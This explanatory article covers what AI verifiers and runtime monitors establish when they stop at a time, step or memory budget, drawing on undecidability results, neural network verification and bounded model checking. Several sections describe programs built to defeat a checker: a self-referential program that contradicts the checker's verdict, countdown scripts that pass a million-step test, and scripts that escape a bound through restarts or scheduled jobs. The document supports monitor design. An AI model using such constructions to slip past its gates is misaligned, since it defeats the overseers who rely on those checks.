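# What AI verifiers and runtime monitors guarantee when they stop at a computation budget

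## Why do verifiers and monitors have to stop at a budget?

Verifiers and runtime monitors are programs that check whether another system, here usually an AI system, meets a stated requirement. Almost all of them work under a budget, which limits the steps, time, memory, search depth or tokens a check may use before it must stop. Suppose an AI agent that tidies a company's shared drive writes a script, and a checker has two seconds to decide whether the script may run. The requirement is that the script never deletes a file outside one folder. The script contains a loop whose number of repetitions depends on a file that the script downloads first. After two seconds, the checker has found a way for the script to delete the wrong file, proved that no such way exists, or not finished. If it hasn't finished, somebody has to know what the unfinished check establishes and what should happen to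 the script.

### Two kinds of checker, three verdicts

A verifier tries to prove or refute a property for all the inputs or runs in a stated set, usually before the system acts. For the script, it would analyse the code and cover every file that the download could return. A runtime monitor checks a system while it runs and can raise an alarm, block an action or hand over control. It would intercept each of the script's delete commands and block any that points outside the folder. The monitor's task is easier because it checks one run and one command at a time, but it has to finish each check before the command runs.

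In practice, verifiers and monitors overlap. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, sells a runtime check on chatbot answers. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* explains that language models translate the answer into logical formulas, which an SMT solver then compares with the customer's rules. An SMT solver, the core component of many verifiers, searches for values that make every formula in a set true, or tries to show that no such values exist. A monitor that uses a solver can therefore run long for the same reasons as a verifier.

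A check ends with one of three verdicts: "holds" if it established the property, "violated" if it refuted it, and "unknown" if it did neither. SMT-LIB (2026), the standard for the commands and responses of SMT solvers, calls these "unsat", "sat" and "unknown". Users normally give the solver a description of a violation, so "unsat" (no values fit the description) means that the property holds. The standard also lets a solver attach a reason to "unknown", and it predefines two, which are that the solver ran out of memory or that its method is incomplete for formulas of this class. It helps to check the reason before raising the budget, because more memory may well settle a query that ran out of it but may do nothing for a query that the method cannot handle.

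### The terms of art

A tool is sound if every "holds" or "violated" verdict it returns is correct. A checker that returns "unknown" for every script is sound but useless. A tool is complete if, given enough time, it reaches "holds" or "violated" on every question it accepts. A checker that tries all 65,536 inputs is complete for a script that always stops and takes a 16-bit number as input.

That definition sets no upper limit on "enough time", so a complete verifier is not guaranteed to finish within two seconds. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report on an annual contest between neural network verification tools in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. According to the report's description of one entrant, PyRAT, the tool always gives a true or false result on one common class of networks "given enough time". The contest's scoring shows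 how its organisers value the two properties. A correct verdict earns 10 points, a timeout or "unknown" earns none, and a wrong verdict loses 150.

Most tools work with a set of behaviours that is easier to compute than the system's exact behaviour. Say the script can delete only the even-numbered files from 2 to 10. The set "any file from 2 to 10" is an over-approximation because it contains every behaviour the system can show and possibly others. If the protected file is number 12, it is outside the over-approximation, so the property holds. If the protected file is number 7, the over-approximation includes it even though the script can never delete it, and the checker must either compute a tighter set or return "unknown". An under-approximation contains only behaviours the system can show, but possibly not all of them. An example is a set of three test runs that deleted files 2, 4 and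 8. If any of these runs had deleted the protected file, that would have proved a violation. Since none did, the tests don't show whether an untried run would delete it.

What a finite record can show also depends on the type of requirement. A safety property requires that something never happens, so a finite record can refute it. For example, a log showing that the script deleted a file outside the folder refutes "the script never deletes a file outside the folder". A liveness property requires that something eventually happens, and no finite record can refute it because the event could still come later. A log without a completion report therefore doesn't refute "the script eventually reports that it has finished". The software newsletter Computer Things points out that a system that does nothing satisfies every safety property, so real requirements usually need some liveness as well.

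### Some questions have no procedure that always ends

The halting problem asks whether a given program, started on a given input, ever stops. Turing proved that no procedure can always finish and give the correct answer for every program and input. Running the program settles the question if it stops, but a program that is still running after a year could stop later or run forever.

Rice's theorem extends the result from stopping to behaviour in general. If a property concerns what programs do rather than how their text looks, and some programs have it while others don't, then no procedure that always ends can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property. One such property is never deleting a file outside a given folder.

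The obstacle arises even with short, simple programs. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) studies a gatekeeper that must judge an AI assistant's programs from their code. One example program checks each even number from 4 upward and performs the forbidden operation if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. It is safe exactly if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which mathematicians have neither proved nor refuted. They know of no counterexample below $4 \times 10^{18}$. The program passes test runs of between ten and a million steps, but no checker can at present prove it safe, even with a two-year time budget.

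Pérez-Acle also proves that observing a program will eventually confirm any violation of a prohibition, but no procedure can confirm every program that never violates it. For the requirement that a program eventually answer every request, no procedure can confirm all the programs that comply, and none can confirm all those that do not.

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, apply Rice's theorem to AI models to show that no program can decide, for an arbitrary model, whether its outputs always satisfy a given non-trivial standard. They stress that this result concerns arbitrary models, so it does not rule out deciding the question for a restricted class. A feed-forward neural network, in which data passes once through a fixed series of layers, does a fixed amount of arithmetic and always stops. If its input has $L$ bits, one could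 in principle try all $2^L$ inputs. A language model generating text, however, keeps producing tokens (words or pieces of words) until it produces an end marker, and nothing guarantees that it ever will. Developers therefore cap the number of tokens. Even with that cap, an agent that calls the model in a loop is not guaranteed to stop unless someone caps the loop as well.

These theorems describe the worst case and don't imply that checks usually fail. In simulations on 2.2 million random programs, Pérez-Acle found that the obstruction is adversarial rather than typical. That is less reassuring when the script was written by an agent that might have a reason to get past the check.

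### Others are decidable and still too expensive

Exact verification of neural networks is the standard example. Many networks are built from ReLUs, units that pass a positive input on unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. Once each ReLU is fixed in one of these two modes, the whole network reduces to linear arithmetic, which computers handle quickly. But if $s$ ReLUs could be in either mode for the inputs in question, there are up to $2^s$ cases.

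*Certified Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) puts this into a cost model. For a network with $M$ weights, one pass that computes bounds layer by layer takes a number of operations proportional to $M$, and $K$ passes take time $O(KM)$. Such passes are sound but over-approximate, so they may end in "unknown" with plenty of time left. A complete verifier, in the worst case, repeats that work for each combination of modes:

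$$\text{Time}_{\text{complete}} = \Omega(2^s) \cdot O(KM).$$

With 40 undecided ReLUs, that is about a trillion repetitions. *Certified Learning under Distribution Shift* presents this exponential growth as unavoidable for any complete verifier, which is a slightly stronger claim than anyone has proved. *Reluplex* (2017), which introduced an early solver for ReLU networks, showed that verifying even simple properties of them is NP-complete. Nobody knows a fast general method for NP-complete problems, and most computer scientists believe that none exists, but nobody has proved it.

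Some queries take far less work than the worst case. *Reluplex* proved several properties of networks intended for use aboard aircraft, each with 300 ReLUs, even though the two modes of each ReLU allow about $2 \times 10^{90}$ combinations. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) explains that the solver puts off splitting a ReLU into separate cases for as long as it can, but may still take exponential time on some queries. Nobody can reliably tell in advance which queries these will be, so the user sets a limit on computation.

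### What a budget counts

Wall-clock time is the limit that matters to somebody waiting for an answer, and the two-second checker uses it. But the amount of work that fits into two seconds depends on the processor and on what else the machine is doing. If a proof takes 1.8 seconds on a developer's laptop and 2.3 seconds on a busy server, the same script under the same rules gets "holds" on the laptop and "unknown" on the server. If the checker is sound, a difference in speed can move a verdict to or from "unknown", but it cannot turn "holds" into "violated". According to Kaulen and colleagues, the neural network contest deals with these differences by giving every question its own timeout and running all tools on rented machines of equal cost. The organisers also measure each tool's start-up time on tiny networks and adjust its timeouts accordingly.

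Counting steps avoids the problem, because the same program on the same input takes the same steps on a slow machine as on a fast one. Wasmtime's *Interrupting Wasm Execution* documents both approaches for a sandbox that runs untrusted code. "Fuel" counts the work, and a program with a given amount of fuel always stops at the same place unless something else in it varies. "Epochs" follow the clock, so the same program may stop at different places on different runs, or finish on some of them. Epochs slow programs by around 10 per cent, and fuel slows them by more.

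SMT solvers offer the same choice. *Resource limits*, from the documentation of the solver cvc5, describes a counter that goes up when the solver makes a decision, restarts its search or derives a new lemma. When the counter reaches its limit, the solver continues to a safe point and returns "unknown" with an explanation. The time limit for a single check can overrun, since the solver may be in a subroutine that does not increment the counter. The time limit for the whole run kills the process, but it has no effect when another program sets it through the solver's programming interface, so a monitor that embeds cvc5 and sets only that option runs it without a limit.

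Counting operations also has a weakness, which Lopes (2020) described for the solver Z3 in *Limit Z3 without timeouts*. Z3's counter adds up operations from very different algorithms, so a given limit may end one query during preprocessing and let another run far into the search. With a fixed count, the verdict is reproducible but the delay is uncertain. A gate that must answer within two seconds therefore needs a time limit as well, and when a query reaches the time limit first, the verdict again depends on the machine. Reproducibility is also limited because SMT-LIB requires the same result only for the same sequence of commands on the same machine, and it lets each solver define what it counts.

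Memory limits stop searches that store too many intermediate cases. They may not be repeatable, because a request for more memory can succeed on one run and fail on the next. Wasmtime's *Deterministic Wasm Execution* suggests reserving the maximum amount of memory before the program starts. A limit on search depth, such as "all sequences of up to 20 actions", is easy to repeat but is a poor guide to running time. If there are ten choices for each action, each extra level multiplies the work by ten. Token limits apply when a language model does the checking. Each token takes roughly one pass through the model, so the cap bounds the work. But models usually pick tokens partly at random, so two runs under the same cap can reach different verdicts.

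### An end without an answer

Whatever it counts, a budget guarantees that the check ends, but the check may end without an answer. People forget this most easily when a check has found nothing. If a checker runs the Goldbach program for two seconds, finds no forbidden operation and reports "holds", it has not established that the property holds. It could correctly report that no forbidden operation occurred within the first million steps, but that is a much weaker property. Even for that property, Pérez-Acle proves that a checker that is always right must use nearly the whole step limit on some programs.

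The designer must still decide what happens to the script when the verdict is "unknown". The system can fail open, which means letting an action through when the check does not finish, or fail closed, which means blocking it. The designer can also provide a fallback, an action or controller that takes over when the check gives no verdict in time. For example, the script might run on a copy of the drive or go to a human reviewer. Some products leave this choice to the customer. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* warns that a check may time out or return "TOO_COMPLEX" when the rules involve exponents or irrational numbers. It adds that the checks only report findings and never block, so the application's developer decides, perhaps without noticing, whether an unchecked answer reaches the user.

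Failing open rewards code that is hard to analyse, which is the wrong incentive if the agent is under suspicion. Failing closed does little harm when a script can wait until tomorrow. It makes no sense for a car at speed, because blocking the next steering command is itself an action and possibly a bad one. The designer of such a system needs a fallback controller that can bring the car to a stop.

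## What does a limit on steps make decidable, and at what cost?

The two-second budget in the shared-drive example limits the checker. One can also limit the question to what the script does in its first $T$ steps. A computer can always answer this question by running the script for $T$ steps, but for some scripts, no checker that is always right can be much faster than the run. Both results come from Pérez-Acle's preprint, which has a single author but relies on classical proofs short enough to retrace.

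### What watching can confirm when there is no limit

A procedure confirms a group of programs, in Pérez-Acle's sense, if it eventually accepts every program in the group and never accepts one outside it. It may run forever on programs outside the group. Running a program can confirm, in this sense, that it violates a prohibition.

No procedure does the same for compliance, as a construction in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) shows. For any program $P$, the construction gives a new program that runs $P$ in isolation and then performs a harmful action. The new program does harm if and only if $P$ halts. A procedure that could confirm every harmless program could therefore confirm every program that never halts. Running $P$ confirms the ones that do halt. Running both procedures side by side would therefore always determine whether $P$ halts,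 which Turing proved no procedure can do.

Pérez-Acle applies the same construction to two other requirements. Confidentiality requires that a program given one secret bit publish the same output for both values of the bit. Responsiveness requires the program to eventually answer every request. The last column of the table shows whether each new program meets its requirement if $P$ never halts, and the result is the opposite if $P$ halts.

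| Requirement | What the new program does | If $P$ never halts |
|---|---|---|
| Never perform the forbidden action | Runs $P$ silently, then performs the action | complies |
| Output never depends on the secret | Runs $P$ silently, then publishes the secret bit | complies |
| Output never depends on the secret | Publishes 0 at once if the secret is 0; if it is 1, runs $P$ silently first and then publishes 0 | violates |
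| Eventually answer every request | On request number $n$, runs $P$ for $n$ steps; loops forever if $P$ halted, answers otherwise | complies |
| Eventually answer every request | On every request, runs $P$ silently, then answers | violates |

Each row rules out a procedure that confirms the group in its last column, because such a procedure would confirm that $P$ never halts. Confidentiality and responsiveness each have one row for compliance and one for violation, so neither can be confirmed in general. The prohibition has only one row because watching a run can confirm a violation. The confidentiality result assumes an observer who reads the published values in order but has no clock, and so cannot tell a finished run from a slow one. The result might differ for another observer.

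The table follows a general rule. Membership in a group of programs can be confirmed if and only if some finite record of a program's visible behaviour is enough to put it in the group, whatever it does afterwards, and a procedure can list those records. "Publishes a signed attestation before acting" meets this condition, but "never deletes" does not, because the next step could be a deletion. People who write rules for agents can sometimes use this by requiring a visible act instead of forbidding an act forever.

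A runtime monitor avoids the problem because it doesn't have to predict what a program will do. *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms* (Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider, 2006) compares monitors with checks that accept or reject a program before it runs. The checks can enforce exactly the decidable policies. A monitor can also enforce a prohibition that is undecidable in advance, by blocking the forbidden event when it is about to happen. But no monitor can enforce the paper's example policy that an untrusted program must behave as it would if a certain secret file did not exist. The monitor would have to compare the actual run with one that never took place. Rewriting the program so that directory listings leave out the file does enforce this policy.

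Assuming that a superintelligent machine can run any program on any input, Alfonseca and colleagues concluded that nobody can compute a strategy for containing it. Researchers at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk objected in *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) that Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can settle every mathematical statement. They added that engineers verify particular programs and could build an AI that does not execute arbitrary subroutines. The impossibility result does not rule out verifying a particular program.

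The second describes a design choice that developers of coding agents have not made. An agent that writes and runs scripts in a general-purpose language can run any program. The gatekeeper cannot control which scripts the agent writes. It can only refuse some of them, for instance by admitting only scripts in a restricted class that it can check.

### A limit of T steps

If the requirement is changed to "no forbidden action in the first $T$ steps", the checker can run the script for $T$ steps and see whether a forbidden action occurs. Bounded confidentiality takes two runs, one for each value of the secret, and a comparison of what each has published by step $T$. Bounded responsiveness needs a second limit, on the number of requests, and takes one run per request. All of these checks finish and correctly answer the bounded question.

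A single run is enough only if the checker has the script's input. Hamlen and colleagues give "terminates within 100 computational steps" as an example of a policy that is decidable over all inputs. In 100 steps a program can read at most 100 symbols, so a checker can decide the policy by trying every input of that length. With a two-symbol alphabet, that means $2^{100}$ inputs, or about $1.3 \times 10^{30}$. The file that the script downloads counts as input. If the gatekeeper has a copy of the file, the check takes $T$ steps. Otherwise, it may have to cover every file that the server could send.

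### The program that does the opposite

A checker cannot always save time by reading the code instead of running it. Pérez-Acle shows this by adapting the proof of the time-hierarchy theorem, a classical result that machines with more running time can solve strictly more problems.

Let $D$ be a checker that always finishes and is always right about whether a program performs the forbidden action within $T$ steps. Somebody who has the code of $D$ can write a program $d_T$ that works as follows:

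1. It obtains a copy of its own code. This is a standard technique, and on an ordinary computer the program can copy itself from memory.
2. It runs $D$ on that code and the number $T$, without doing anything visible.
3. If $D$ returns "holds", it performs the forbidden action. If $D$ returns "violated", it stops without performing it.

Suppose that $D$ returns its verdict early enough for $d_T$ to act before step $T$. If the verdict is "holds", $d_T$ takes the forbidden action within the limit, and if it is "violated", $d_T$ never takes the action, so the verdict is wrong either way. Since $D$ is always right, it cannot finish that early, and $d_T$ must still be running $D$ at step $T$ or within a few steps of it.

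Running $D$ inside another program is slower than running it directly. If this multiplies the time by a constant $c$, then the number of steps $t$ that $D$ needs on this question satisfies

$$t \ge \frac{T - c_0}{c} - \ell_T,$$

where $c_0$ is the handful of steps that $d_T$ takes to act on the verdict and $\ell_T$ is the length of the question in bits. "About $T$ steps" therefore means a fixed fraction of $T$. With a tenfold slowdown, $D$ might finish in a tenth of $T$, but whenever $T$ doubles, the time that $D$ needs roughly doubles too. The program itself stays short, because the only part that grows is the number $T$, which takes 20 bits for a million steps and 40 for a trillion.

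Pérez-Acle also ran the construction with eight checkers and eight limits, from 8 to 1,024 steps. One checker simulated the program for the whole limit, which took $T + 1$ steps, and was right about its own adversary every time. The other seven were wrong about their own adversaries every time. They included a checker that ran the simulation for half the limit, one that searched the code for the forbidden operation, one that always returned a favourable verdict and one that flipped a coin.

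$d_T$ can only contradict a definite verdict, so a checker can avoid being wrong by returning "unknown". The theorem therefore allows fast, sound checkers that sometimes return "unknown", and it sets no bound on average running time. It rules out a check before execution that is always right, always gives a definite verdict and is always faster than running the program in a sandbox. Keeping the checker's code secret makes $d_T$ harder to write but does not make the checker more accurate.

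The same idea works without a limit. Suppose a program searches for a certificate of its own safety that a given verifier would accept, and performs the forbidden action if it finds one. A sound verifier can never accept such a certificate, so the program searches forever and is safe, but the verifier can never certify it. Pérez-Acle built these programs for four simple sound verifiers, and each program was only about 950 characters longer than the verifier it was built for.

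### Finite memory does not rescue the checker

Real computers have finite memory, so whether a program ever performs the forbidden action is decidable in principle, even without a time limit. A program that uses $m$ bits of memory, including its position in the code, can be in at most $2^m$ different states. If it runs for more than $2^m$ steps without reading new input, it must have returned to an earlier state and will repeat itself forever, so if it has not performed the forbidden action by then, it never will.

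Waiting $2^m$ steps is impractical even for a tiny memory. At a billion steps a second, 100 bits (less than 13 bytes) would take about 40 trillion years. Many programs repeat or halt long before that, but setting $T = 2^m$ in the construction above gives a program for which every always-correct checker needs a fixed fraction of the $2^m$ steps. Pérez-Acle proves that a checker that is always right about programs with $m$ bits of memory must itself use more than about $m$ bits. Melo and colleagues similarly point out that checking every program on one computer takes a bigger computer, and checking that one takes a still bigger one.

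### What happens after step T

A correct verdict about $T$ steps can come just before the program performs the forbidden action, as it can with $d_T$. If $D$ is always right and is still running at step $T$, then $d_T$ has not performed the forbidden action within the limit, so the correct verdict is "holds". When $D$ eventually returns that verdict, $d_T$ performs the forbidden action.

Simpler programs do the same. One of Pérez-Acle's templates counts down from a number $d$ and performs the forbidden action at step $2d + 3$. With $d = 499{,}999$, it passes a test of a million steps and performs the action on the next step. A program can also run for a long time without a large number in its code. The preprint of the containment article, by Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), mentions a Turing machine with five working states that halts only after 47,176,870 steps.

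So the verdict is useful only if something stops the script at step $T$. The checker and the sandbox must also measure the limit in the same unit. If the checker simulated a million steps and the sandbox stops the script after two seconds, the script may take a hundred million steps, of which the check covered one per cent. A limit on the number of instructions, like the fuel in Wasmtime, avoids this mismatch. Repeated runs can also take the script beyond the steps that were checked. An agent that can restart the script gives it another $T$ steps, and a script that saves its counter to a file can continue where it left off. Either the limit must apply to all runs combined, or the check must cover every state in which an earlier run could have left the drive.

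Stopping the script does not stop actions it has already started. By step $T$ it may have scheduled a job for midnight, started another process or sent a file to an outside server. A check for deletions within $T$ steps will miss all of these unless the requirement also forbids scheduling, starting processes and sending files. Stopping can also cause damage, because a script that moves a file by deleting the original and then writing the copy loses the file if the limit falls between the two operations. Hamlen and colleagues note a related problem with monitors, which may raise an alarm late in a run and then have to roll back partly completed work.

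Stopping a program can make it violate confidentiality. Suppose a program publishes an endless row of zeros, quickly if the secret bit is 0 and slowly if it is 1. The complete outputs are the same, so the program complies under the model without a clock. If the sandbox stops it at step $T$, one output is longer than the other, and anybody who counts the zeros learns the secret. The bounded test would report a violation that exists only when the program is stopped.

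### How often random programs outlast a test

These constructions are deliberately designed to mislead a test, and Pérez-Acle measured how often programs behave the same way by chance. The main simulation drew 200,000 random programs at each of eleven lengths, from 4 to 24 instructions, for a simple machine with three registers. It tested each program with limits from 4 to 4,096 steps. Of the programs, 1.6 per cent were unsafe. The table gives the share of unsafe 24-instruction programs that the test wrongly passed at each step limit.

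| Steps tested | Unsafe programs wrongly passed, at length 24 |
|---|---|
| 8 | 30.2% |
| 16 | 2.9% |
| 32 | 0.2% |

A test of 64 steps missed two unsafe programs in the whole population, and tests of 128 steps or more missed none. At length 4, even the 8-step test missed none. The error of a short test grows with program length because longer programs can run for more steps before the violation, although most did not. The median unsafe program performed the forbidden action between step 2 and step 6 at every length.

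"None" means none among the programs whose true status was known. The simulation never labelled a program safe just because it timed out. It labelled a program only if the run halted, returned to an earlier state or met another sound criterion, or if the code alone established the program's status. It left unresolved programs out of the error counts. This is careful, but the excluded programs could include one that violates the rule very late.

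For confidentiality, raising the limit beyond 64 steps did not reduce the share of compliant programs that the test wrongly rejected, which was between 0.03 and 0.37 per cent, depending on program length. The test wrongly rejected 5,433 programs at 1,024 steps and 5,434 at 4,096 steps. Each of these programs published the same endless sequence in both runs but at different speeds, like the program with the zeros. The test made no errors on the 305,340 compliant programs that halted in both runs within the limit.

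The simulation used random programs, so we can't use it to estimate how often an AI agent's scripts behave this way, or the error rate of a deployed gate. Useful scripts are not random strings of instructions. A script that tidies a drive may loop over 50,000 files before it reaches the line with the mistake, and 128 steps would cover only the start of that loop. An agent that wants to get past the gate can choose a program like $d_T$ or the countdown every time.

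### Systems built to halt

Melo and colleagues therefore propose building AI systems so that they always halt. They suggest a counter over the whole agent, including its outer loop, that forces the system into a final state when the count runs out. There should be few enough final states, perhaps 32, for human specialists to examine each one. They also suggest an objective in which the penalty for running past the deadline is larger than the total reward the system could earn. The counter is the stronger safeguard because it stops the system regardless of what it has learned, while the penalty only makes training favour systems that stop.

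A fixed cap on steps makes the safety question decidable. A system that takes at most $T$ steps can read at most $T$ symbols, which leaves a finite number of inputs to try. A global counter provides that cap if the designer sets its value in advance. Halting on every input is not enough by itself. Melo and colleagues write as though it were, but their argument works only for inputs of a fixed size. Pérez-Acle gives a counterexample for inputs of any size. For any program $P$, one can write another program that takes a number $n$, runs $P$ for $n$ steps, and returns 1 if $P$ halted and 0 if it did not. This program halts on every input, but whether it always returns 0 depends on whether $P$ runs forever, which no procedure can decide for every $P$.

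In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, another single-author preprint, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) objects that finiteness makes the question decidable for one fixed system, but a system that modifies itself may later have a different configuration, and no procedure can certify a property across all finite configurations. This objection holds if nothing limits how large the system may grow. If the designer also caps its size, only finitely many configurations remain, and the obstacle is again the amount of computation required.

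A language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has $10^{5000}$ possible prompts of 1,000 tokens. Melo and colleagues concede that trying every input is intractable, and they propose holding systems to a tractable limit, such as $2^{80}$ steps. At a billion steps a second, that many steps would take 38 million years, or 38 years on a million machines.

A system can be easy to check and still violate the property being checked. For example, a script that stops at its fourth step is easy to check even if it deletes the wrong file at its third. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that decidability does not guarantee alignment. For systems that halt, they propose a filter that runs a judge function on each output and replaces any rejected output with a harmless dummy. The filter judges only the outputs that actually occur, so it avoids a search over all inputs. The judge function must capture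 what people want, which they call the main difficulty. The filter also examines one output at a time, so an agent could do harm through a series of outputs that each pass.

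## What has a verifier established when it is stopped early?

A verifier that reaches its budget returns "unknown", but by then it has often proved something narrower than the requirement, such as that the requirement holds for half of the inputs or for every run up to a certain length. Users rarely see these partial results. In *Conditional Model Checking*, Beyer, Henzinger and colleagues (2011) complained that verifiers that run out of time or memory do a lot of work and report none of it. They called this by far the most common outcome in practice. What an unfinished check has proved depends on the method, and some methods produce intermediate results that are false as statements about the whole system.

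### Branch and bound on neural networks

Complete verifiers for neural networks usually use branch and bound. One example is α,β-CROWN, which won the 2025 contest that Kaulen and colleagues report on. The verifier works with a margin, a number $m(x)$ that is positive exactly when the network meets the requirement on input $x$. For an image classifier, the margin could be the score of the correct label minus the highest score of any other label. The property holds if the smallest margin over all inputs in the stated set is positive. In outline, the algorithm in *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2017) works as follows:

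1. Compute a lower bound on the margin over the whole set. Also run the network on a few inputs, because the margin at any input is an upper bound on the minimum.
2. If the lower bound is positive, the property holds on this set. If some input has a margin of zero or less, that input is a counterexample and the verdict is "violated".
3. Otherwise, split the set into smaller parts and repeat steps 1 and 2 on each part, where the bounds are usually tighter.
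4. Stop when every part has a positive lower bound, when a counterexample turns up or when the budget runs out.

A network with two ReLUs is enough to see what happens at a cut-off. Let

$$m(x) = 1 - \text{ReLU}(x) - \text{ReLU}(-x), \qquad -0.8 \le x \le 0.8.$$

The simplest way to get a lower bound is to bound each ReLU separately. Each lies between 0 and 0.8, so the margin is at least $1 - 0.8 - 0.8 = -0.6$. This bound is too low because the verifier has not used the fact that the two ReLUs can't both be 0.8 for the same $x$. It has established only that the minimum margin is at least $-0.6$, so the verdict is "unknown".

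The verifier can now split the range at 0. For $x$ between 0 and 0.8, $\text{ReLU}(-x)$ is zero, so the margin is at least $1 - 0.8 = 0.2$. The same calculation gives 0.2 for the negative half, so the property holds over the whole range. If the budget runs out after the positive half, the verifier has proved the property for every $x$ from 0 to 0.8, but for negative inputs it still has only the bound of $-0.6$. It must therefore return "unknown" for the whole range, although its proof for the positive half is as valid as in a finished run.

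Replacing the 1 with 0.7 gives a network that violates the requirement.

| | With 1 | With 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Lower bound before the split | −0.6 | −0.9 |
| Lowest margin in tests at $x = 0$ and $x = \pm 0.5$ | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Lower bound on each half after the split | 0.2 | −0.1 |
| True minimum | 0.2 | −0.1 |

Before the split, both networks get "unknown" and pass all three tests, so a user who sees only those results can't tell them apart. After the split, the second network still has a negative lower bound on each half, and running it on $x = 0.8$ gives a margin of $-0.1$, so that input is a counterexample. Many verifiers run a quick search for such inputs before they compute any bounds. NNV, another entrant in the contest, first runs the network on a fixed number of samples, then runs increasingly precise analyses until it reaches a verdict or runs out of time.

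Branch and bound also gives an anytime result, which is valid whenever the algorithm stops and tends to improve the longer it runs. *Fast and Complete* (2020) explains that the lowest bound among all the parts is a lower bound for the whole set, provided the method used on each part is sound. *Improved Branch and Bound for Neural Network Verification via Lagrangian Decomposition* (2021) adds that the bound on a part is at least as tight as the bound on the larger set it came from, so splitting never makes the overall bound worse. If the verifier had split the first network's range at 0.4, it would have got $-0.2$ for the part from $-0.8$ to 0.4, and 0.2 for the rest. The verdict would still be "unknown", but the user would know that the margin never falls below $-0.2$. That may be good enough if the margin is a clearance in metres, but if it is the difference between two label scores, a negative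 bound leaves open whether the network ever picks the wrong label.

The overall bound also may not show progress. If the verifier stops after the positive half, it has settled half of the inputs, but the lowest bound is still $-0.6$, because the negative half keeps the bound computed for the full range. The user therefore needs a list of the settled parts as well as the bound.

That list is harder to interpret for large networks. *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound* (2022) notes that splitting the input range is inefficient when the input has many dimensions, and that splitting on whether a ReLU is active or inactive works far better. A settled part might then consist of all the inputs for which ReLU 17 is active and ReLU 52 is not. Running the network on an input and checking those two ReLUs shows whether the input belongs to that part. But the number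 of settled parts is a poor measure of how many inputs are settled. If 63 of 64 parts are settled, the last one may contain most of the inputs that matter, or the only violation.

Some tools save their unfinished work for later. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) describes a verifier that returns the list of parts along with its verdict, so a later call on a related question can start from those parts instead of the full set. The later call still has to compute a bound for each part. Reusing the parts usually saves a lot of time, but it can slow the verifier down when the list gets too long.

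### Bounded model checking

Branch and bound leaves some inputs unchecked. Bounded model checking covers all the inputs but leaves long runs unchecked. It is a method for programs with loops, like the script that tidies the shared drive:

1. Choose a number $k$ and replace each loop with $k$ copies of its body, which is called unwinding the loop.
2. Write a formula that is true exactly when some input makes the unwound program violate the requirement.
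3. Give the formula to a solver. If it finds values that make the formula true, they describe a real violation. If it shows that there are none, no violation occurs within $k$ repetitions.

For a system that moves from state to state, *2LS for Program Analysis* (2023) gives a formula equivalent to

$$\exists x_0, \dots, x_k:\ \mathit{Init}(x_0) \wedge T(x_0, x_1) \wedge \dots \wedge T(x_{k-1}, x_k) \wedge \big(\mathit{Err}(x_0) \vee \dots \vee \mathit{Err}(x_k)\big).$$

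Here $\mathit{Init}$ marks the possible starting states, $T$ holds between each state and its possible successors, and $\mathit{Err}$ marks the states that violate the requirement. The states reachable in $k$ steps under-approximate the full set of reachable states, so this check can miss violations that take more than $k$ steps.

The script's loop runs once for each line of the file it downloads. A check with $k = 20$ therefore covers every possible file of up to 20 lines, but not longer files.

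Most tools raise $k$ one step at a time. This repeats some work, but if the budget runs out while the solver is working on $k = 21$, the user still has the result for $k = 20$. A tool that starts at $k = 50$ and runs out of time during that check has established nothing, not even for $k = 1$.

*Software Verification with CPAchecker 3.0* (Baier, Beyer and colleagues, 2024) shows how far a bounded check can be from a full proof. CPAchecker is an open-source verifier for C programs. The paper's example program takes two arbitrary numbers $n$ and $x$, sets $y = n - x$, then repeatedly subtracts 1 from $x$ and adds 1 to $y$ while $x$ is larger than $y$. The requirement is that $x + y = n$ after every repetition. This is obviously true, but bounded model checking would have to unwind the loop about $2^{31}$ times to cover every run. That would take about 25 days at a thousand unwindings a second,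 which is optimistic because the formula keeps growing. CPAchecker reaches its time limit and returns "unknown". When the loop condition was changed so that the loop could run at most twice, the same method proved the property.

### From k steps to all steps

The simplest way to extend a result for $k$ loop repetitions to all runs is to show that no run needs more than $k$. The tool adds an unwinding assertion after the last copy of the loop body, stating that the loop has ended. If the solver proves both this assertion and the original property, the property holds for every run. If the assertion fails, $k$ was too small. Diffblue's *CProver manual* gives a binary search example for CBMC, a bounded model checker for C. Six unwindings are enough, and with fewer, CBMC reports a failed unwinding assertion. For unbounded loops, the manual recommends using CBMC only to find bugs.

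Without the unwinding assertion, CBMC ignores runs that go past the unwinding limit, and a user may mistake a clean report for a full proof. Diffblue therefore lists setting a limit without the assertions among the options that make the analysis unsound, and CBMC prints a warning. According to Ubuntu Manpages, CBMC has added the assertions by default since version 6.0, as one of its standard checks. A single option turns off all the standard checks, so a user who sets it to silence an unrelated warning also loses the assertions.

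For systems that run forever, the tool needs a completeness threshold, a number of steps within which any possible violation must occur. A program with $m$ bits of memory must repeat a state within $2^m$ steps, so $2^m$ is one such threshold. *Linear Encodings of Bounded LTL Model Checking* gives a smaller one, the length of the longest path from a starting state that never visits the same state twice. For a counter that goes from 0 to 9 and starts again, stored in ten bits, the first threshold is 1,024 steps and the second is 9. For real programs, even the smaller threshold is often more steps than the tool can check.

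k-induction avoids the threshold by proving two statements:

1. Base case: no run violates the requirement in its first $k$ states.
2. Inductive step: whenever $k$ states in a row meet the requirement, so does the next one. The tool has to prove this for any such sequence, whether or not the system can reach it.

Together they cover runs of any length. CPAchecker easily proves the example with $x$, $y$ and $n$ this way, because if $x + y = n$, then $(x - 1) + (y + 1) = n$ as well.

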